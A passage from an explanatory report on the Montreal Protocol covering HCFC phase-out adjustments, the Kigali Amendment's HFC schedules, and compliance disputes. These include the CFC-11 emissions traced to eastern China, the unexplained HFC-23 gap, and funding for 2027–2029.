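| 2025 | 5 tonnes, for servicing | 325 tonnes |
| 2030 | 0 | 0, plus a servicing allowance averaging 25 tonnes a year until 2040 |

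If the developing country consumed only HCFC-22, its limit would fall from about 16,400 actual tonnes in 2015 to 5,900 in 2025.

The deal brought the phase-out date forward by ten years for both groups, as summaries usually say, but this made little practical difference to developed countries' consumption. The old schedule already limited them to 0.5 per cent of their baseline in the 2020s, for servicing old cooling equipment, and the new one set the limit at zero but kept the same allowance as an exception. The deal reduced their permitted consumption only in 2010–2014, by a total of 500 tonnes for a country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes.

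The change was much larger for developing countries. If the country in the example had kept its use at 1,000 tonnes, the old schedule would have let it consume 27,000 tonnes from 2013 to 2039. The new schedule allows 11,625 tonnes, including the servicing allowance. Any growth before 2015 would have widened the gap.

The adjustment also set the first cuts in HCFC production, which the Beijing Amendment had only frozen. A developed country with a production cap of 1,200 tonnes a year could make 300 tonnes a year from 2010, plus 120 for developing countries' basic needs.

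### The servicing tails

The parties allowed a small supply of HCFCs after the phase-out dates because a well-kept air conditioner can outlast the schedule and is expensive to scrap early. The allowance covers only equipment that exists by a cut-off date, which is 1 January 2030 in developing countries. An owner there who installs an HCFC air conditioner in 2029 may refill it with newly made gas until the end of 2039, and with recycled gas after that.

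For a baseline of 1,000 weighted tonnes, the developing countries' tail is 250 weighted tonnes over the decade, or about 4,500 actual tonnes of HCFC-22. The developed countries' tail is 50 weighted tonnes, and those countries may not carry unused allowance from one year to another.

The 2018 adjustment, agreed in Quito, widened the permitted uses of both tails, the allowances originally meant for servicing cooling equipment, but left their ceilings unchanged. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* shows that developing countries gained the same fire-protection, rocket and burn-treatment uses as developed countries. The rocket solvents and burn spray are unrelated to servicing, so a country that no longer needed its allowance for cooling equipment could now use it for these purposes instead.

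The text also lets the parties permit extra HCFCs, outside the tails, for any use they agree is essential. The HCFC phase-out previously had no such clause, though the parties had promised in their 2007 decision to consider one. The clause has no ceiling, so it could eventually matter more than the new uses, although the parties must approve each amount. The United Nations' notice to governments, *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), cites Article 2(9), which the parties had also used to tighten the schedule in 2007. The change took effect on 21 June 2019.

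Developed countries made the request little more than a year before their phase-out. The United States proposed one adjustment, and Australia and Canada proposed another. Russia asked for the medical spray and the rocket solvents. Nigeria warned that exemptions could open a "floodgate" of requests from others, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 November 2018* (2018).

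During the same week, several developing countries asked for the same treatment and for permission to keep using HCFCs in air conditioning in very hot countries beyond 2025. Some governments called the hot-country request a "blank check". The parties agreed only to examine whether the schedule could be more flexible. Developing countries withdrew the request for equal treatment on the understanding that the new uses would apply to them as well. This loosened their tail eleven years before it was due to begin.

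The parties explained the change by citing the technology panel's report of a continuing need for HCFCs in fire protection and a few niche uses. The decision, published on the UN's treaty portal InforMEA, encourages countries to reduce and then end the rocket and medical uses. The panel must also report in 2023 and 2027 on whether substitutes exist.

The 2007 decision had scheduled a review of the developing countries' tail for 2025. In July of that year, delegates left the tail at 2.5 per cent and concluded that this needed no formal decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Shrinking the tail would have required a proposal and the agreement of the parties. The Bulletin also describes the tail as limited to refrigeration and air conditioning, which has not been true since the Quito change took effect.

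### HCFCs in the air

HCFCs were still building up in the atmosphere in 2018, when the scientific panel told the parties that the increase had slowed since 2014. *A decrease in radiative forcing and equivalent effective chlorine from hydrochlorofluorocarbons* (Western et al., 2024) found that chlorine from HCFCs, weighted by its effect on ozone, had since begun to fall, from about 321.7 parts per trillion in 2021 to 319.3 in 2023. The warming that HCFCs cause declined by a similar proportion.

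That is a fall of less than 1 per cent in two years. The gas has a lifetime of about twelve years, so roughly 8 per cent of it breaks down each year, and new releases were still replacing about 95 per cent of that loss. Much of the newly released gas comes from old equipment and foam, and some from feedstock use. The fall should speed up as the old equipment empties, since developing countries had to cut their consumption to 32.5 per cent of baseline in 2025, after these measurements ended.

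## Extending the treaty to HFCs: the Kigali Amendment, 2009 to 2026

Many of the firms that gave up CFCs and HCFCs moved to HFCs, which often warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016, the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and added HFCs to the treaty, which until then had limited only chemicals that deplete ozone.

### How fast HFCs were growing

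The treaty weights HFCs by global warming potential, which is the warming a tonne of gas causes over 100 years relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The text of the amendment, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*, assigns 1,430 to HFC-134a, a common refrigerant in cars and refrigerators. HFC-32 has a value of 675 and HFC-125 has a value of 3,500. The air-conditioning blend HFC-410A is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125.

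In 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a tenth-anniversary briefing. At that rate, consumption doubles every five to seven years. Most of the growth came from firms replacing CFCs and HCFCs, as the treaty required, and the rest from people buying more refrigerators and air conditioners.

The Secretariat cites a 2022 projection by Velders and colleagues in which, without the amendment, yearly HFC emissions rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. That is average growth of under 4 per cent a year, well below the 2016 pace. The agreed schedule would prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050 and 0.1°C of warming by mid-century. For 2100, governments usually quote "up to 0.5°C" of avoided warming, which is the top of the 0.3 to 0.5°C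 range that The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) attributes to the UN-backed scientific assessment.

HFCs were still a small part of the climate problem. *The Montreal Protocol*, a background page by the American climate-policy group C2ES, puts them at less than 1 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, while the Secretariat's figures imply nearly 3 per cent for 2020. Either way, the case for limiting them rested mainly on their expected future use.

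### Whether they belonged in an ozone treaty

The objection raised in the 2007 talks, that warming was a matter for the climate treaties, was stronger for HFCs because the Kyoto Protocol already covered their emissions. Opponents could also question whether an ozone treaty had authority over gases that do not deplete ozone.

Supporters pointed to the Vienna Convention, which requires the parties to protect people and the environment against "adverse effects", including changes in climate. But the Convention concerns effects that come from changing the ozone layer, and a strict reader could say that HFCs have no such effects. Supporters had a stronger argument that firms were adopting HFCs because the parties had banned the older chemicals, so the extra warming was partly a side effect of the treaty. The legal dispute mattered less because an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

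Developing countries had a further reason to prefer the climate treaties. Kyoto required emission cuts only from developed countries, whereas a limit under the Montreal Protocol would eventually bind India and China too.

Practical considerations favoured controlling HFCs under the ozone treaty. Climate treaties deal with emissions, which for HFCs means leaks from a huge number of machines. The Montreal Protocol limits production and imports, and there are far fewer factories and importers to monitor. The Secretariat argues that this model suited HFCs because substitutes existed for many of their uses. Developing countries could also draw on the Multilateral Fund for the extra costs.

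In the end the parties kept HFCs in both systems. Article III states that the amendment does not remove HFCs from governments' commitments under the climate treaties, so a country is still responsible for its HFC emissions under those treaties while it limits supply under the Montreal Protocol.

### Seven years of talks

Two island states, the Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed bringing HFCs under the treaty in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico made a joint proposal later that year. For several years, India, China, Brazil and the Gulf states would not agree to open formal negotiations.

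They also had objections unrelated to the choice of treaty. Companies in rich countries held patents on many of the newest substitutes. Some substitutes worked poorly in very hot weather, when an air conditioner has to push heat into air that is already hot. Many factories in developing countries had only recently switched to HFCs, or were about to, and would have to convert again.

China moved first, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in June 2013 to work together on reducing HFCs through the Montreal Protocol while leaving the accounting of emissions to the climate treaties. Article III of the Kigali Amendment follows the same compromise. India made its own proposal in 2015, under which developing countries would not face a freeze until the early 2030s. That November, in Dubai, the parties agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016 and to deal with the developing countries' concerns first.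 A month before the final meeting, donor governments and foundations offered about $80 million, partly to encourage developing countries to accept an early freeze.

The parties then answered the remaining objections in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which they adopted together with the amendment. Developed countries promised "sufficient additional financial resources". The Fund would pay for patents, royalties and the safe handling of flammable gases, and compensate producers for profits lost when they closed a plant. A factory that had already taken the Fund's money to switch to HFCs could apply again to switch away from them. The hottest countries received an exemption, and India, Pakistan and eight countries in the Middle East a later schedule.

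It is hard to say which of these concessions was decisive. China and India both changed position before negotiators had agreed on the financial terms, which suggests that high-level diplomacy got the talks started. The financial terms and later dates probably explain why the talks ended in an agreement that the Gulf states could also accept. Delegates finished at 7.45 a.m. on 15 October 2016, after sitting all night.

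### The four schedules

Earlier schedules mostly distinguished only between developed and developing countries, but the Kigali Amendment splits each group in two. All its limits are percentages of a baseline measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, the weight of each gas multiplied by its global warming potential.

| Countries | Baseline: average HFC use in | Plus this share of the HCFC baseline | Limit, as a share of baseline |
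|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | 90% from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 25% | 95% from 2020, 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 65% | 100% from 2024, 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040, 20% from 2045 |
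| Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 2024–2026 | 65% | 100% from 2028, 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042, 15% from 2047 |

The final cuts are 85 per cent by 2036 for developed countries, 80 per cent by 2045 for most developing countries and 85 per cent by 2047 for India's group. India's group ends with a deeper cut than other developing countries but is allowed to use more along the way: from 2028 to 2050 its annual limits add up to 16.6 times its baseline, against 13.6 times for the others. Most of its reduction comes in 2047, when its limit falls from 70 to 15 per cent of its baseline. This is the largest step in the amendment, and these governments have two decades to prepare for it or ask for a postponement.

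### What the HCFC share adds to the baseline

Suppose a developing country in China's group used an average of 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year in 2009 and 2010, the years that set its HCFC baseline. At a warming potential of 1,810, that equals 18.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2020–2022 the country used an average of 4,000 tonnes of HFC-134a a year, which equals 5.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its HFC baseline adds 65 per cent of the HCFC figure (11.8 million) to that 5.7 million, which gives 17.5 million tonnes, about three times its actual HFC use.

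The 2024 freeze therefore leaves this country a lot of room to increase its HFC use. If that use grew by 10 per cent a year from 2021, the country would first exceed its limit in 2032, eight years after the freeze began and three years after the first cut. By 2045 it would have to cut its use to 3.5 million tonnes.

The parties did this because developing countries still had to end HCFC use by 2030, and some of the replacements would be HFCs. But if the country in the example replaced all its HCFC-22 with the same weight of HFC-410A, it would need 20.9 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, well over the 11.8 million that the HCFC share provides. With HFC-32, it would need only 6.8 million. Countries that choose gases with a lower warming potential can therefore run more air conditioners under the same limit.

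In 2020–2022 the treaty also allowed developing countries to use HCFCs up to 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline, so their HFC baseline roughly equals the HFCs they used plus the HCFCs they were still entitled to use. The HFC baseline for India's group includes the same 65 per cent, but its baseline years are 2024 to 2026, when its HCFC limits averaged only about 43 per cent, so the difference gives the group extra room to grow. Developed countries' HFC baseline includes part of their HCFC baseline, which in turn includes a fraction of their 1989 CFC use. That CFC use therefore still slightly raises the amount of HFCs they may use in 2036.

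The parties chose baseline years for developing countries that were still in the future, as they had in the 2007 HCFC deal. For a country in China's group, using an extra million tonnes of HFCs in one of the three baseline years raises the baseline by a third of a million tonnes, which allows about 5.5 million extra tonnes between 2024 and 2044. The funding rules partly offset this incentive to increase use. The Fund will not pay to convert factory capacity added after 1 January 2020, or after 1 January 2024 in India's group, so a firm that expanded late to gain a larger quota would have to pay for its own conversion.

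### Hot climates and technology reviews

The high-temperature exemption covers three kinds of air conditioner: multi-split systems, ducted split systems and packaged commercial units with ducts. A country qualifies if, over ten consecutive years, it averaged at least two months a year with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C. The parties listed 34 countries, mostly in Africa and the Middle East, but not India.

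At least a year before its freeze, a listed country must tell the Secretariat that it intends to use the exemption. The exemption lasts four years, and the parties can extend it after the technology panel and a group of outside experts on hot climates have assessed whether substitutes have become suitable. Exempt gases do not qualify for conversion funding. The parties also agreed to postpone any compliance case for 2025 and 2026 over HCFC-22 in the same kinds of equipment, provided the country met its HCFC schedule for other uses. Otherwise, a country could have had to replace HCFC-22 with an HFC and then replace the HFC a few years later.

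The technology panel must review the alternatives to HFCs every five years, starting in 2022. The parties asked for a separate review four or five years before 2028, to help them decide whether to delay the freeze for India's group by two years if the group's demand had grown beyond a certain threshold. The panel reported in 2024, and the parties asked for an update in its 2026 assessment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/10*. The update will cover the cost and availability of alternatives, and safety standards. The parties set up no matching review to consider an earlier freeze, though they could still propose one as an ordinary adjustment.

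### Why HFC use does not fall to zero

The parties call the HFC schedule a phase-down because countries may keep using 15 or 20 per cent of their baseline indefinitely. Some uses had no good substitute. A longer draft of the Ozone Secretariat's anniversary briefing from July 2026 gives the example of asthma inhalers, whose makers switched from CFCs to HFCs and would need medical approval again to change propellant. In Britain, inhalers accounted for about 11 per cent of emissions of fluorinated greenhouse gases in 2022, up from 8 per cent a decade earlier, because other users switched sooner. Makers of some fire-suppression systems have no fully workable alternative either.

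Because the limit counts warming rather than weight, the remaining allowance can also cover much more HFC by weight than the percentages suggest. The 3.5 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent left to the country in the example would allow about 2,400 tonnes of HFC-134a a year, 5,200 tonnes of HFC-32, or 28,000 tonnes of HFC-152a, which companies are developing as an inhaler propellant. A country could in principle use more HFCs by weight in 2045 than it did in 2021 and still comply.

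A complete ban would have covered gases with a fairly small warming effect, at a high cost for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided. But an indefinite allowance leaves producers a permanent market. Governments can later shrink that market by adjustment, or expand it by permitting extra HFCs for exempted uses, as the amendment allows. They agreed to consider in 2029 how such exemptions should work.

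### Ratification and the first cuts

The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties, with over 92 per cent of the world's population, had ratified it. The United States Senate did not approve it until September 2022. From 2033, parties must ban trade in HFCs with states that have not joined it.

Later or gentler schedules have not always been enough to bring countries into the amendment. allAfrica's list of the 22 governments still outside in November 2026 includes five of the fifteen countries with such schedules: Iran, Iraq and Qatar from India's group, and Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan from the slower group of developed countries. That is a third, compared with about 9 per cent of all other countries. Some of these governments had other troubles, including war and sanctions, so their absence may have little to do with HFCs.

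A country can also ask for easier terms after it has joined. At a meeting in July 2026, Azerbaijan, which had recently ratified the amendment, put the slower developed-country schedule on the agenda, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The amendment lets the parties decide which countries follow that schedule, so they could add a country without changing the treaty's text.

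World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. All but one of the developed countries met their first two targets, and nearly all the developing countries with a 2024 freeze met it. By 2024 the European Union had cut its consumption by 72 per cent from its baseline, when the treaty required 40 per cent, and it plans to reach 88 per cent by 2027. Consumption in developing countries had already started to fall in 2023, which the Secretariat calls "a significant achievement" because they had no obligation to cut yet.

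The timing is also consistent with stockpiling, a less flattering explanation. Developing countries' use peaked in 2022, the last baseline year for most of them, when every extra tonne raised their future limits. The worldwide peak came a year before most developed countries had to deepen their cuts from 10 to 40 per cent. Importers who stockpiled in those years would have raised the peak and lowered demand afterwards, though the totals don't show how much of this happened. One year of decline is also too little to establish a trend, and India's group was still in its baseline years in 2026, when it had an incentive to increase its use.

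The limits were also loose for most developing countries. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that 14 of 122 countries with data had consumed more than their baseline in the latest year reported (EIA, 2025). The other 108 were at or below it, as expected given the size of the HCFC share in the baselines. A few countries also found mistakes in their baseline figures and asked to revise them.

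### Baselines and the pandemic

The baseline years, 2020 to 2022, fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many countries imported fewer refrigerants than usual. The effect on a country's baseline depended on how much HCFC it had used. If the country in the earlier example had lost 40 per cent of its HFC use in those years, its baseline would have fallen only from 17.5 to 15.2 million tonnes. A small island might normally use HFCs equal to 1 million tonnes and have an HCFC share of only 0.2 million. The same drop would lower its baseline from 1.2 to 0.8 million tonnes, which is less than its normal use, so it would break the freeze when its use returned to normal.

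The parties first invited affected countries to submit their 2022 figures by May 2023 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat). At the meeting that October, Cuba proposed adjusting the treaty, with support from Kyrgyzstan (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). The parties instead adopted *Decision XXXV/16* (Ozone Secretariat), which left the treaty's baseline formula unchanged. Saint Lucia, one of the 14 countries above their baselines, has a deferral until its 2026 data. The parties therefore in effect relaxed the limit for particular countries. Adjusting the formula could have raised the limits of every country with the same baseline years, including those that did not need the help.

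### Proposals to go faster

The parties replaced the first CFC schedule within three years and the first HCFC schedule for developing countries within twelve years. They have not tightened the HFC schedule since 2016. The developed-country limits in the current treaty text (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 2J*) are the same as those agreed in Kigali.

Campaigners want that to change. Durwood Zaelke and Zerin Osho of the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, an advocacy group, argued in The New Indian Express in October 2026 that the treaty succeeded by starting with modest cuts and strengthening them. They also argued that cutting HFCs slows warming within a few decades because HFCs are short-lived compared with carbon dioxide. EIA (2026) warned that equipment using high-warming HFCs could become entrenched. A machine sold this year may need refilling for well over a decade, so a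 later cut does less good than an earlier one of the same size.

The Secretariat expects global cooling capacity to more than triple between 2022 and 2050, and without further action cooling emissions could almost double despite the amendment. Much of that would come from electricity use, which an HFC limit does not cover. The Secretariat also cites studies of China and India which found that switching refrigerants faster could cut HFC demand well below what the treaty requires. Most plans that developing countries have submitted to the Fund would already cut HFCs faster than the schedule requires.

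That last fact can support either side. If countries are already below their limits, the parties could tighten the limits cheaply and prevent a later rebound. But removing unused allowances would do little for the climate at first, and some governments may want to keep them in case growth is faster than they expect.

Opponents also have practical reasons. Developing countries must finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030, often with the same officials and technicians who work on HFCs. Some alternatives, such as propane, are flammable, and repair workers need training and equipment to handle them. Refrigerated trucks have few good substitutes. Firms are wary of investing in some replacements because governments may restrict them as PFAS, the long-lasting pollutants known as "forever chemicals". Many machines cause more emissions through the electricity they use than through leaking refrigerant, so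 a hurried switch to less efficient equipment could increase total warming.

Money is probably the hardest obstacle. In 2025 the parties asked for the study of the Fund's 2027–2029 needs to cover scenarios for a faster HFC phase-down, according to EIA. By then donors were arguing that even the existing budget was too large, and in 2026 they agreed to an amount well below the panel's estimate. In September 2026 a group of foundations set a goal of raising $100 million for HFC cuts and efficient cooling, according to KT Press' *Ten Years After Kigali Amendment, the Race to Deliver on Sustainable Cooling* (2026). Spread over the 91 countries with approved first-stage plans, that would be about $1.1 million each.

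At the November 2026 meeting, 14 civil society organisations called for faster HFC cuts, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. The *Kigali +10 Declaration to Advance Global Atmospheric Protection*, posted for the same meeting, offers support to countries that "choose to move faster than required" but contains no new dates or percentages. The parties will also not have a firm baseline for cuts in India's group until those countries have reported their 2026 consumption, which they will start to do in 2027.

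## Enforcement, measurement and money under strain, 2012 to 2026

The parties judge whether countries are keeping to schedules like the one agreed in Kigali mainly from the figures governments report about themselves. Since about 2012, measurements of the air have not matched some of those figures.

### The non-compliance procedure

Article 8 of the 1987 treaty left the parties to decide how to treat a country that broke its limits, and they adopted a full procedure at Copenhagen in 1992. A case begins when a government reports its own failure, another party raises a doubt, or the Secretariat notices a figure above the limit. It then goes to the Implementation Committee, which has ten member governments, two from each of five regions. The committee seeks a settlement, usually a plan with dated targets, and recommends a decision to the annual meeting of the parties. The meeting may offer help,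 issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals.

For three decades the parties relied on help and cautions to enforce the limits. In 1995 Russia told them it could not stop making CFCs by 1996. The parties tied foreign funding to yearly progress despite Russia's objections, and donors later paid to close the plants. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

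Most compliance cases are smaller. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) records that 194 of the 198 parties had reported their 2024 data by the end of October 2025. Libya had returned to its HCFC limits, while Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia had cases open over their HFC limits. Saint Vincent offered to comply by 2035, eleven years after its freeze began, and the parties asked for a revised plan. They let Mali choose between writing a plan and asking to revise its baseline data. They also approved baseline revisions for eleven other countries, including Brazil and Nigeria. Such revisions may correct poor records, but they can also end a breach without any change in how much gas a country uses.

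The parties treated North Korea more severely. It had repeatedly exceeded its limits for both making and using HCFCs, and in November 2025 they suspended all HCFC trade between it and the other parties until it complies or they decide otherwise. IISD notes that they had never done this before. The effect may be small, because North Korea makes its own HCFCs and UN sanctions had already held up the Multilateral Fund's projects there. The decision was probably politically easy, since few governments had much trade to lose.

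### How scientists found the CFC-11

The procedure cannot catch production that a government does not report. By 2010 the treaty had banned CFC production everywhere except for exempted uses, and governments had reported producing almost no CFC-11 since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas, but scientists expected its concentration to keep falling.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated from air measurements at remote sites around the world that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

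Scientists calculate CFC-11 emissions by comparing the amount destroyed each year with the fall in the total. Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and sunlight destroys 2 per cent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes, new emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. If the fall slows to 37,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to 63,000.

The result depends on how fast the stratosphere destroys the gas, which varies with its winds. If it destroyed only 93,500 tonnes in the later period, emissions rose to 56,500 tonnes, and the increase was half as large as it appeared. Using more detailed models, Montzka's team also found that the rise was real but might be up to 50 per cent smaller than their main estimate.

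Two other observations suggested new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, as it would if emissions in the north had risen. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants. The researchers thought old equipment was an unlikely source and concluded that someone was probably making the gas without reporting it.

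A year later, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues reported in *Nature* that most of the increase in CFC-11 came from around Shandong and Hebei, two provinces in north-eastern China. They used stations on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which record a spike in the gas whenever the wind brings polluted air from the mainland. They then ran weather models backwards from each spike to estimate where the gas had come from.

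Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Rigby's team found no significant increase in the other regions they could observe, but much of Asia, Africa and South America had no suitable stations nearby. Nobody has established where the rest of the gas came from.

### The foam makers and the fall in emissions

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) reported that 18 Chinese makers of insulating foam, in ten provinces, had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11. Makers said it was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, and produced better foam. China was also cutting its HCFC supply to meet the 2007 schedule, so a tighter limit on one chemical may have encouraged the illegal use of another.

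The Chinese government inspected foam factories, closed illegal producers and promised better monitoring. It disputed the scale of the problem because its inspectors had found far less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied. In February 2021, two papers in *Nature* reported that emissions had fallen. One was by Montzka's team and the other by a group led by Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea.

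| Area | Periods compared | Change in CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2002–2012 and after 2012 | +13,000 ± 5,000 |
| Eastern China | 2008–2012 and 2014–2017 | +7,000 ± 3,000 |
| World | 2018 and 2019 | −18,000 ± 6,000 |
| Eastern China | 2014–2017 and 2019 | −10,000 ± 3,000 |

World emissions of CFC-11 in 2019 were about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Foam holds most of its gas for decades, so some damage is still to come. Montzka's team estimated that the illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam and equipment. The range is wide because nobody knows how much the factories made or how quickly the foam leaks. The team expected any further ozone loss to be limited if the fall in emissions lasted.

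Some of the decline in production may have come before the first paper and the publicity of 2018. Park's group found that eastern China's emissions of two related gases had dropped one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did. One of them, carbon tetrachloride, is the raw material for CFC-11. The group concluded that production had declined during 2017 and 2018. Inspections and publicity probably kept the factories from restarting.

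The parties never declared China in breach. At their 2018 and 2019 meetings, they asked for more data and better monitoring, and left enforcement to Beijing. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025) argues that the case exposed major gaps in the treaty's reporting and compliance rules. The case also shows that the parties can get a result without a formal finding, at least when scientists can identify the source region and its government is willing to act.

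### The missing HFC-23

Scientists have found a similar gap for HFC-23, the by-product of making HCFC-22 that factories were once paid to destroy, and this gap has not closed. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required countries to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable". In 2025 the expert panels told the parties that emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements exceeded the emissions in reports and inventories by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes.

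HFC-23 warms the climate more than 14,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. The gap is therefore equivalent to at least 134 to 186 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If factories make 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, they would have to produce 320,000 to 440,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, and destroy none of the HFC-23, to release that much.

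The panels have found no new industry or source that could explain the gap. The gap widened from 2015, the year the market for the old destruction credits ended. The technology panel called the timing a coincidence and said any link would be speculative. A link is plausible, because a factory that is no longer paid to run an incinerator has a reason to switch it off. But the same pattern could come from poor estimates of how much HFC-23 each plant makes, or from processes nobody has counted. EIA notes that emissions have lately fallen, though the gap has not closed.

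The parties disagreed more sharply over how to investigate than they had over CFC-11. At the November 2025 meeting, one delegation wanted the panels to examine the discrepancy "in Eastern China that began around 2015". Others objected to naming a region, and the final text did not name one. The parties asked for another update and invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to describe voluntarily how they estimate their emissions.

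A year later in Kigali, the parties took another small step. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they encouraged governments to share emissions data derived from air measurements and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. Sharing is still voluntary, and no country has to explain differences between its own report and the measurements. With CFC-11, independent scientists using existing stations had published the location of the emissions before delegates could argue about whether to name it.

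### Feedstocks and nitrous oxide

Factories can also release controlled chemicals legally. The treaty does not count chemicals used as feedstock as production, and in 1992 the parties agreed to disregard "insignificant quantities" that escape during manufacture. They assumed that a chemical used up in making something else would mostly stay out of the air.

That assumption now looks doubtful. EIA cites the scientific panel's 2022 estimate that emissions from a range of ozone-depleting feedstocks were equivalent to as much as 146 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2019. EIA's *Four before Forty* (2025) puts emissions from all fluorochemical production at up to 492 million tonnes a year. That figure is the campaign group's own estimate and includes HFCs, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. The group also links feedstock to some of the unexpected CFC emissions that scientists have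 measured.

In 2025 the European Union and Switzerland proposed a modest decision that would have asked the technology panel for regular updates and governments for any emissions data they had. EIA, which observed the talks, says that Saudi Arabia and India led the opposition. Saudi Arabia argued that the treaty's definition of production already dealt with feedstock, and India argued that countries had no obligation concerning emissions. Other delegates worried about extra paperwork and about duplicating the UN climate treaty. When only one paragraph of the proposal remained, the United States and Australia rejected it because an earlier decision already covered the subject, and the meeting ended without a decision.

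EIA replies that Article 9 of the treaty requires parties to cooperate in exchanging information on ways to reduce emissions. That is a fair argument against refusing to discuss the subject, but Article 9 concerns research and technology, and a duty to cooperate is much looser than a duty to report what each plant releases. To limit feedstock itself, the parties would have to narrow an exemption that the London Amendment of 1990 added to the treaty and that their chemical industries now rely on.

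The treaty does not limit nitrous oxide. Its ozone-depleting potential is about 0.017, meaning that a tonne destroys about 1.7% as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11, but people release far more of it. Human emissions of roughly 10 million tonnes a year are equivalent to about 170,000 tonnes of CFC-11, more than three times the amount of CFC-11 released in 2019. In 2009, A. R. Ravishankara and two colleagues at NOAA calculated that nitrous oxide was already the most important ozone-depleting emission.

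Most nitrous oxide from human activity comes from soils treated with fertiliser and manure, which a treaty built around factories and importers cannot easily control. EIA wants the parties to begin with industrial sources such as chemical plants, where the gas is a by-product, as HFC-23 is. Civil society groups at the 2026 meeting also listed rising nitrous oxide among the emerging threats to the ozone layer, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. Governments have not started work on the gas, though Lesotho may resubmit the assessment request it withdrew in July.

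### Monitoring stations and import licences

More stations would help with several of these problems. Experts advising the parties have identified ten possible sites in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam have offered to host stations. The European Union was trying to raise €4.5 million, and in June 2026 the Fund agreed to pay for pilot projects.

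Governments disagreed about what a station would be for. At the July 2026 talks, Saudi Arabia and India stressed that hosting was voluntary and that stations would not be used for policing. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would also have to consent. A station on Jeju can detect emissions in Shandong, so requiring neighbours' consent could let the countries being monitored block a station. In November the parties discussed finance, data-sharing and liability, but they could not agree on arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision.

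They also failed to agree on licences for imports and exports, which the treaty has required since the Montreal Amendment of 1997. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) contains two proposals. African governments wanted common procedures for detecting illegal trade and handling seizures, a study of free licensing software, and an assessment of training needs. Australia, Canada, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland wanted governments to check companies' declarations against customs data and to report where their imports came from.

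The last request addresses a gap in reporting. Parties are supposed to report where their exports go, but reporting where imports come from is voluntary, and many parties don't do it. If one country reports selling 100 tonnes to another, and the buyer records only 60 tonnes of imports in total, 40 tonnes may have gone to smugglers. If the buyer records 200 tonnes without naming the sellers, nobody can tell whether the 100 tonnes arrived.

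Many developing countries feared that new duties would burden small ozone offices. India objected that publishing the names of countries that miss reporting deadlines could be seen as punitive. The parties could not agree even on additional voluntary tools and postponed the matter to 2027.

### The money for 2027 to 2029

The argument over the Fund began with its previous budget. In 2023 the parties agreed on a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, compared with an average of about $500 million for earlier three-year budgets, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). A large sum was unspent by the end of the period. For 2027 to 2029 the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new contributions and $335 million is carried over.

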